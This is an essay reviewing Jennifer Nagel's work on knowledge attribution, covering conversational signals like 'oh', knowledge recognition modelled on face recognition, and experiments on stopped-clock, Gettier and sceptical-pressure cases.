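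In a study by Janet Olson and Elise Masur, mothers replied in words 93% of the time when babies pointed something out. If the mothers mentioned a state of mind, it was almost always seeing, as in "oh, you see the balloon!" Babies therefore hear a factive state named while they are in it.

The sociologist John Heritage argued in 1984 that "oh" marks a change in what the speaker knows or is aware of. If Alice tells Bob that Carlos is having a party on Friday, Bob's "oh" shows that this is news to him, whereas "yeah" would show that he had already heard. In the CANDOR corpus, a large collection of recorded conversations, listeners produce about a thousand words of such feedback per hour. "Yeah" makes up 39.9% of it, "mhm" 15.3% and "oh" 7.3%, so listeners say "oh" a little more than once a minute.

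Nagel (2019), in *Epistemic Territory*, goes further than Heritage and holds that "oh" signals a gain in knowledge rather than just information. People also say "oh" to false rumours, but she compares this with the white-tailed deer, whose tail flash means danger even though many alarms are false. How often people say "oh" can't settle whether it signals knowledge or belief, since a signal of new belief would be just as common. Her argument depends on what conversation is for. If conversation only brought people's beliefs into line with each other, they could all be wrong together, whereas sharing knowledge also keeps their beliefs in line with the world. That would explain why conversation persists if it usually spreads knowledge, but it doesn't show that conversation usually does so.

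Heritage calls the matters on which people treat someone as knowing that person's epistemic territory. William Labov and David Fanshel demonstrated its effects in interviews with New Yorkers. Whenever someone mentioned a burglary, the interviewer said, "And you never called the police." This was grammatically a statement, spoken with falling intonation, but everyone answered it as a question because only the person interviewed was in a position to know. Patients answer a doctor who says "You're married" for the same reason.

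Heritage calls the better-informed party on a topic K+ and the other K−. A gap between them keeps the conversation going until the K− party is satisfied. People can misjudge these positions, so what others recognize someone as knowing may differ from what that person actually knows. For example, friends will take a man's word about his own dog even when he is mistaken. They may doubt a woman who really did see something extraordinary, and she then has to argue from premises they already accept.

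Keeping track of all this during a conversation looks like hard work, a problem Evan Westra and Nagel take up in "Mindreading in conversation" (2021). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, standard theories assume that speakers constantly and rapidly infer what others have in mind, but many experiments suggest that attributing mental states, at least beliefs, is slow and taxing. Westra and Nagel propose that speakers mostly monitor what the other person does and doesn't know, which doesn't require a second picture of the world. On their view, speakers need to work out beliefs mainly in special situations, such as deception or argument. This applies the point about Sally and the ball to conversation, and it relies on the same disputed view that knowledge is easier to recognize than belief.

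Nagel has also begun to study conversations with machines, in work separate from the Locke Lectures. Her website lists a paper called "Natural and Mechanical Conversations" as forthcoming from the American Philosophical Association.

In the abstract of an Oxford talk, *Metacognition and backchannel in conversation*, Nagel argues that words like "oh", "huh?" and "mhm" let two people check each other's contributions and build common knowledge. She says large language models use these signals badly because of both their training and their design. This makes conversations with them a less valuable source of knowledge. The effect is subtle when one party is human and much more striking when both are machines.

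### Recognizing knowledge like a face

To learn something by taking a speaker's word for it, a listener must be able to tell that the speaker knows. Nagel's fifth lecture explains this ability by comparing it to face recognition. An average adult can recognize about 5,000 faces, quickly and accurately, without being able to say how.

Seeing that two different pictures show the same person is often the hard part of recognizing faces. Nagel (2023), in *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, describes an experiment in which British participants sorted 40 photographs by identity. The photographs showed only two people, both Dutch celebrities, but the typical participant saw seven or eight, and none of the 20 got it right. Almost all of the 20 Dutch participants sorted them perfectly, because they knew the faces and had learned from experience how each one varies.

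Researchers can picture face recognition as a map, or "face space", in which similar images lie close together. Each familiar face has a prototype and a region made up of the points nearer to that prototype than to any other. Facebook's DeepFace (2014) learned to sort images by person, using 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people, without being told which features mattered. It gave each possible identity a probability, and its error was −log *p*, where *p* was the probability it had given to the right person. The error is about 0.11 at *p* = 0.9 and about 2.3 at *p* = 0.1, so confident mistakes led to the largest corrections. Google's FaceNet (2015) placed images directly in a face space of 128 dimensions and was 99.63% accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, compared with about 97.5% for people.

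Nagel uses face space to explain safety, a condition that many philosophers place on knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, someone knows a truth only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. The desert traveller fails this test because he would have believed there was water just as firmly if the hollow had been dry. In Williamson's more exact version, if someone knows something on a certain basis, then any similar belief they hold on a similar basis in a close case is also true.

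It is hard to say which cases are close. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, reports objections that people can know something without their belief being safe and that safety can't explain every Gettier case. Nagel answers by looking at how a skill works. A judgment about a face is safe if the image lies far enough inside its region that small changes would not move it across the border. A correct judgment is still unsafe if the image is near the border.

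She then applies the same idea to recognizing knowledge. People meet many cases of knowing and not knowing, and find out which was which when they act on what others tell them. Eventually they see someone as knowing if the case is closer to a prototype of knowledge than to any prototype of ignorance.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an observer judges whether people know which way up a coin is. The observer gives each case two scores from 0 to 10, one for how clearly the person can see the coin and one for how long they have looked at it. The prototype of knowledge is at (8, 8) and the prototype of ignorance is at (2, 2). The border runs halfway between them, where the two scores add up to 10.

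| Case | Position | Distance to knowledge | Distance to ignorance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana studies a coin in her palm | (7, 8) | 1.0 | 7.8 | knows |
| Ben glimpses a coin across a dim room | (5.5, 5) | 3.9 | 4.6 | knows |
| Ben, in slightly worse light | (4.5, 5) | 4.6 | 3.9 | doesn't know |

Losing one point for clarity would reverse the verdict on Ben but not the verdict on Ana. The observer may be right that Ben knows, but she could easily have been wrong, so she doesn't know that he knows. She can still know that Ana does. Real cases would involve many more dimensions and several prototypes of both knowledge and ignorance, since each takes many forms.

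This account would explain why philosophers have failed to define knowledge. Nobody can write down a short rule that picks out a friend's face, because the skill depends on many examples rather than a few principles. Recognizing knowledge should be at least as complicated, since recognizing a face is only one way of knowing something. A skill learned from examples works well on similar cases and poorly on very different ones. Nagel therefore trusts realistic examples more than exotic ones, such as a clock controlled by an invisible demon.

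The comparison with DeepFace is limited, however, because its trainers knew who was in each photograph. People soon learn whether a speaker was right, but they seldom learn whether the speaker knew or was right by luck.

### Could people be detecting reliability instead?

Nagel argues that when people attribute knowledge, they presuppose a type of state that one can have only towards truths. Events and minds are regular enough in the actual world for people to have such states and to detect them in others. If either varied too much, the presupposition would fail.

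The same rewards might lead people to recognize only reliability, which is weaker than knowledge. Suppose a neighbour is right about train times 98 times out of 100. One observer thinks she usually knows the times but didn't on two occasions. Another thinks only that she is reliable, and expects about two mistakes in a hundred. Both ask her for train times and catch the same trains, so their success doesn't show whose view is right.

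Nagel replies that someone who greets a stranger as a friend, and then hears that the friend has a secret twin, still recognizes people by their faces but looks for a difference between the twins. In the same way, people who mistakenly attribute knowledge learn to distinguish that kind of ignorance from knowledge. If both of the neighbour's mistakes fell on public holidays, an observer who thinks that people who know can't be wrong has a reason to look for the cause, while one who expected a few mistakes may not bother.

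This explains why the stricter idea is useful, but not why it must be true. Some twins are impossible to tell apart, so the assumption that every face is distinctive is false, and Nagel accepts that people keep relying on it because it works well enough. Learning from mistakes doesn't require the stricter idea either, since DeepFace used only probabilities and still improved by learning from its mistakes.

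Gettier cases give Nagel better evidence, because people deny that the desert traveller knows even though he is right, so they must be tracking more than whether someone is correct. But they could be tracking whether a true belief was formed in a way that is reliable in the circumstances, which is roughly how Alvin Goldman's reliabilist theory defines knowledge. That state would also be possible only towards truths, because its definition includes truth. People's success in detecting knowledge therefore can't show that it is a basic state with no parts. AlphaZero's rankings are more promising evidence, because there the truth of a state explains why it exists.

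## Why reflection makes knowledge seem to disappear

Wanda wonders what time it is and glances at a station clock, which correctly shows 4:15. Most people say that she knows the time. If the story adds that the clock is working but has no second hand, and that Wanda looks too briefly to notice if it had stopped, many people say that she doesn't know, although nothing has changed for Wanda and everyone was already aware that clocks sometimes stop.

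### The clock experiment and its critics

In *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013) tested 208 Canadian undergraduates on stories like these. Each student read eight test stories, two of each of four types, mixed with eight others. In the ordinary stories, someone forms a true belief in a normal way. The "sceptical pressure" stories mention a possible mistake that the person hasn't made. In the Gettier stories, something has gone wrong and the person is right by luck, as when Wanda's clock stopped two days ago at 4:15. In the fourth type, the person's belief is false.

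The researchers asked students whether the person knew the fact in question. Those who said yes then had to say whether she knows it or only feels as if she knows it. The researchers counted an answer as a firm attribution of knowledge only if the student also chose "knows" on this second question.

| Type of story | Said yes at first | Chose "knows" again |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true belief | 85.6% | 75.3% |
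| Sceptical pressure | 67.0% | 41.5% |
| Gettier case | 58.9% | 35.4% |
| False belief | 32.2% | 14.3% |

In an earlier analysis of Wanda's case alone, 86% attributed knowledge to her in the ordinary story, 42% when the story mentioned that the clock might have stopped, and 44% when it had stopped. Students did not think that the people in the sceptical pressure stories had been careless, and rated their beliefs 5.97 for justification on a scale from 1 to 7, against 6.45 in the ordinary stories.

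The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who had reported in 2012 that people attribute knowledge in most Gettier cases, objected that the questions in the new study pushed students towards denying knowledge. The table gives them some support, because a majority said yes at first to both the Gettier and the sceptical pressure stories. Nagel and her colleagues had added the second question because people sometimes use "know" loosely, as in "John knew that his team was going to win, and then they didn't". The second question seems to have been necessary, since almost a third of the first answers to the false-belief stories credited someone with knowing a falsehood.

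The second question also affected some stories more than others. Students withdrew 12% of their initial yes answers for the ordinary stories, 38% for the stories with sceptical pressure and 40% for the Gettier cases. Still, a leading question could have the most influence on people who are already unsure. Nagel and her colleagues replied that their original argument stood. The first answers alone show that mentioning a possible error makes people less willing to attribute knowledge, but they don't support Nagel's (2023) stronger summary in *Lecture 1* that the person glancing at the clock "is no longer seen as knowing".

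### Do intuitions vary between people or within them?

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that Gettier intuitions vary with culture. They told American students about Bob, whose friend Jill has owned a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. Someone has stolen the Buick, but Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of the students they classed as Western, 74% said that Bob only believes she drives an American car, compared with 43% of East Asian and 39% of South Asian students.

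Stich (2011) points out in *Do Different Groups Have Different Epistemic Intuitions?* that if one group thinks Bob knows and another thinks he doesn't, they can't both be right. If such disagreements were common, he argues, philosophers could no longer treat their own intuitions as evidence about knowledge.

Nagel had argued that differences of this kind were unlikely, because intuitions about knowledge come from mindreading and the capacity for mindreading is the same in all cultures. Stich replied that no single meaning of "mindreading capacity" makes both claims well supported. He also questioned her use of a model by the psychologist Asher Koriat, in which people reach a quick judgment by sampling considerations from memory, and feel confident when those considerations favor the same answer. Confident people should then agree, but only if they draw on similar considerations. People from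 different cultures might draw on different ones, so two groups could disagree with equal confidence.

Nagel defended her view in a 2013 reply to Stich, and later studies of Gettier cases have mostly favoured her. When her team reused the story about Bob, 59% of students denied that he knew, with no significant difference between ethnic groups. The team cautioned that many of the minority students may have come from families long settled in Canada. Nagel and Wright report that other researchers also failed to reproduce the original difference, and that Edouard Machery and colleagues found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States responded similarly to several Gettier cases.

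But agreement across cultures doesn't solve Nagel's problem. In the first lecture, she also cites John Waterman and colleagues (2018) as showing that sceptical intuitions are robust across cultures. If wide agreement is a reason to trust the intuition that Bob doesn't know, it is also a reason to trust the intuition that Wanda doesn't.

According to Justin Weinberg's *Where Intuitions Conflict* (2026), the philosopher Joshua Knobe argues that much of the disagreement is within people rather than between them, because a single person often has conflicting intuitions. A group that splits evenly may then consist of people who are each torn. Knobe's examples concern matters such as free will, causation and personal identity, but the clock experiment also fits his idea. In about a quarter of the answers to the sceptical pressure stories, the student said yes and then took it back. If Knobe is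 right, a theory must explain why the same person feels drawn to both answers, as well as why some people think Wanda knows and others don't.

### Why an imagined fault counts against Wanda

In *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases* (2012), Nagel doubts that mentioning stopped clocks makes an error seem more likely. Her stories involved fake diamonds, trick lighting, identical twins and unreliable witnesses, and the chances of error must differ a good deal between them. It would be odd if a brief mention of error raised its apparent likelihood in each story just enough to make a majority deny knowledge.

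Nagel's own explanation starts from the fact that people can settle the same question with more or less effort. Wanda reads the time off the clock without thinking about whether it works. A reader who has been imagining stopped clocks would want to watch the clock for a while first. The reader can't think in both ways at once, and Nagel argues that people don't keep track of such differences when mindreading. They consider what evidence someone has and take for granted that she handles it as they would.

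In 2010 Nagel had concluded that readers project their own worry onto Wanda, seeing her as someone who suspects the clock but glances at it anyway and makes up her mind too soon. By 2012 she had two reasons to revise this view. First, if readers saw Wanda as worried, they should think her less sure of the time or less justified in her belief. But 82% said that the people in the sceptical pressure stories held the belief in question, compared with 92% for the ordinary stories, and the ratings for justification fell only slightly. Second, the explanation applied just as well to Gettier cases, where readers also know of a danger that the person in the story doesn't suspect. If it showed that the sceptical intuition was an illusion, it would show the same of the Gettier intuition, which Nagel wants to keep.

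Nagel therefore proposed that readers judge Wanda against their own more careful thinking and mark her down for falling short of it, rather than misreading how she thinks. Readers do this in both kinds of case, but Nagel argues that on reflection the benchmark is fair in only one of them. Suppose Wanda keeps watching the clock. If it is working, she finds that out, and her first glance was as good a guide to the time as it had seemed. If it stopped two days ago, she has to discard what she took from the glance and find out the time in some other way, so she did need to be more careful in order to know.

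This gives Nagel a principled way to trust one intuition and not the other, but it doesn't cover every case. In an example from Gilbert Harman, a man reads a true report that a dictator has died and doesn't realize that false denials are circulating around him. The report he relied on was sound, so checking it wouldn't force him to replace it. Nagel says she could extend her account to such cases but doesn't attempt it.

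The experiment also doesn't show what triggers the benchmark. Jessica Brown suggested a version in which Wanda could have watched the clock to check it but didn't, and was right because the clock was working. Nagel feels no clear pull to deny that Wanda knows the time, even though the story mentions evidence that Wanda failed to collect. Nagel concludes that a story has to suggest that checking might have shown Wanda to be wrong in order to trigger the benchmark.

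### Losing knowledge by doubting

Wanda never thinks about stopped clocks, but Nagel (2019), in *Losing knowledge by thinking about thinking*, considers people who do have such doubts. In a case from Roger White, Hank is looking at his hand when he receives persuasive but false evidence that he has taken a drug that makes people hallucinate hands. His eyes work as well as before, yet he no longer seems to know that his hand is there.

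Some philosophers conclude that even the best grounds for a belief can be undermined. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Hank would still know if he stubbornly kept his belief, but that he would be unreasonable. Nagel disagrees with both because she thinks Hank no longer has the same grounds. At first he believed that his hand was there simply because he saw it. Now he must decide whether to trust his eyes, and even a decision to ignore the warning becomes part of how he reaches his belief. Nagel calls this change "basis displacement". It doesn't show that seeing was a poor way to know, just as forgetting a toothache doesn't show that one never felt it.

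Doubt destroys knowledge only when a person can't resolve it with what she has available. Someone who wonders whether the lighting in a shop is misleading can check it and then know the colour of a table, though this takes an extra step. Nagel also allows that Hank would regain his knowledge if he somehow forgot the warning and looked at his hand again.

Nagel's view requires that the grounds for knowledge include the facts that make it knowledge. Baron Reed gives the example of learning from his brother that the Cubs, a baseball team, have won. Reed holds that he would have had the same justification if his brother had misread the score. For Nagel, Reed's justification when his brother reads the score correctly is the whole chain through which the result reached him from the game, so he would not have had that justification if his brother had misread the score.

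Nagel's view becomes awkward when applied to general conclusions. Someone who has seen many black ravens may conclude that all ravens are black. She would have reasoned the same way if there had been a few white ravens she never came across. Nagel has to say that these would be two different processes, although the only difference is in birds the person hasn't seen. Brown raises this objection, and Nagel admits that it is harder to answer than others.

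Nagel also thinks that it takes very little to displace a basis. Bob Beddor describes Consuela, who sees a red vase and is told that it is a white vase under a red light. Without good reason, she dismisses the speaker as completely unreliable. Nagel replies that just understanding the suggestion would normally change how Consuela is thinking. This is an important concession to the sceptic. A reader's worry about clocks doesn't affect what Wanda knows, but if a passer-by raised the same worry with her and she had no way to check, she might really stop knowing the time.

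### The imagined roadblock

In the Oxford lectures, Nagel connects reflective doubt with model-based learning, which lets a driver plan a route around a closed road, rather than with model-free learning, which underlies habits.

Nagel's handouts don't treat all intuitive judgments about knowledge as model-free and all reflective ones as model-based, though 3:16 AM's account of the lectures comes close to doing so. In *Lecture 6*, Nagel assigns three things to model-based thinking: asking whether a speaker knows something or only believes it, asking whether the speaker wants to deceive, and challenging people for reasons when their knowledge is in doubt. In the fourth handout, *Lecture 4* (2023), she adds working out someone's false belief from a puzzling action, such as reaching for an empty container.

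The quick judgments also use a model, the map of who knows what that people build up through conversation, and Nagel doesn't call them model-free in either handout. People usually use this map to see at once that something falls inside a person's epistemic territory. When they think strategically, they use it to run through possibilities, much as a rat pauses at a difficult junction and simulates each path.

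This raises a puzzle, reported in 3:16 AM. A driver can imagine a roadblock without changing her map of the city, yet imagining a stopped clock changes people's view of what Wanda knows. Part of Nagel's answer is that strategic thinking has a drawback. It lets people imagine "looking down on the subject from a position of epistemic superiority", even when the subject has knowledge.

Nagel's 2012 benchmark can explain the rest. The observer compares Wanda's glance at the clock with the checks he would now want to make, so whether she seems to know depends on how he is thinking. Imagining the fault changes his standard of comparison but not the facts about the clock. By contrast, a driver can imagine that a road is closed, plan a detour and drop the idea, because whether the road is open doesn't depend on how she is thinking.

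In 2012 Nagel described the sceptical verdict as an intuitive illusion that people can correct by reflecting. In the 2023 lectures, however, she argues that strategic reflection leads people astray and that the quick judgment is usually the one to keep. The two accounts can be combined if deliberate thought about error sets off a quick but misleading verdict. But reflection would then both cause the mistake and correct it, so Nagel needs to explain how people can tell which it is doing.

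Although the sixth lecture's title includes "the nature of knowledge", the handout doesn't define knowledge. Its main conclusion about knowledge is that a person can have it without seeming to, or seem to have it when they don't. Wanda can know the time even if an observer thinks she doesn't, so knowing can't require an answer to every challenge an observer might think of.

The lecture ends with a related problem about common knowledge. On the classical definition, two people have common knowledge of a fact if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Harvey Lederman compares this to a hall of mirrors, in which slight flaws blur each successive reflection until the image is unrecognizable. Nagel takes his argument to show that, on this definition, nobody has common knowledge of any empirical fact. Adults also lose track after about five levels of "Alice thinks that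 Ben knows that…".

Yet people seem to share knowledge whenever they talk. Nagel cites a study by Janet Bavelas and colleagues of conversations between people getting to know each other. For 97% of new pieces of information, the listener acknowledged what the speaker had said and the speaker then registered the acknowledgement. These three steps don't refute Lederman, because the classical definition requires infinitely many. But they suggest that people coordinate using something less demanding.

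### Does explaining a doubt answer it?

A sceptic could accept all of this psychology and still say that people ordinarily judge that Wanda knows because they haven't thought about stopped clocks, an oversight that reflection corrects. Psychologists can explain the quick judgment as a habit, just as they can explain the doubt, so a psychological explanation doesn't count against either.

Nagel compares the sceptical intuition to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People can check the lines with a ruler, but they can check an intuition about knowledge only against other judgments about who knows what. When Nagel says that Wanda's glance keeps its value if the clock is working, she relies on one of the judgments that the sceptic disputes.

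Nagel's explanation weakens one argument for scepticism, which cites the feeling that Wanda doesn't know as evidence that she doesn't. Readers become uneasy even though they are told that the clock is working, so their unease isn't a response to anything wrong with it. In the Gettier version, something is wrong with the clock, so the feeling about the ordinary story should be given less weight than a Gettier intuition. But a sceptic can also argue from a principle, such as that people know something only if they can rule out every way of being wrong. Wanda can't rule out a stopped clock in the ordinary story either, and explaining the unease doesn't show that the principle is false. Nagel accepts this limit, saying that her account undercuts some of the motivation for scepticism but isn't meant to refute it.

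Contextualists such as Keith DeRose and Stewart Cohen think that neither verdict has to be a mistake. They compare "know" to "tall". A man can be tall for an American but not for a basketball player, and Wanda can know the time by everyday standards but not by the stricter ones that apply once someone has mentioned stopped clocks. If so, mentioning stopped clocks slightly changes the meaning of "know" without changing anything about Wanda. This view would also fit Knobe's torn individuals, since both of their intuitions could be true.

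Critics reply that anyone can learn how the reference of "tomorrow" changes from day to day, whereas contextualists have only partly explained what raises or lowers the standard for "know." On another theory, interest-relative invariantism, the meaning of "know" is fixed, but people need more evidence to know something when more depends on being right. This theory doesn't explain the clock case, because Wanda is only out for a walk and little depends on the time.

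The clock experiment can't show whether Nagel or the contextualists are right, since both expect fewer people to say that Wanda knows once the story mentions stopped clocks. Nagel and the contextualists disagree about whether someone who says "she knows" after the short story contradicts someone who says "she doesn't know" after the longer one. Each student read only one version, so none of them had to consider this.
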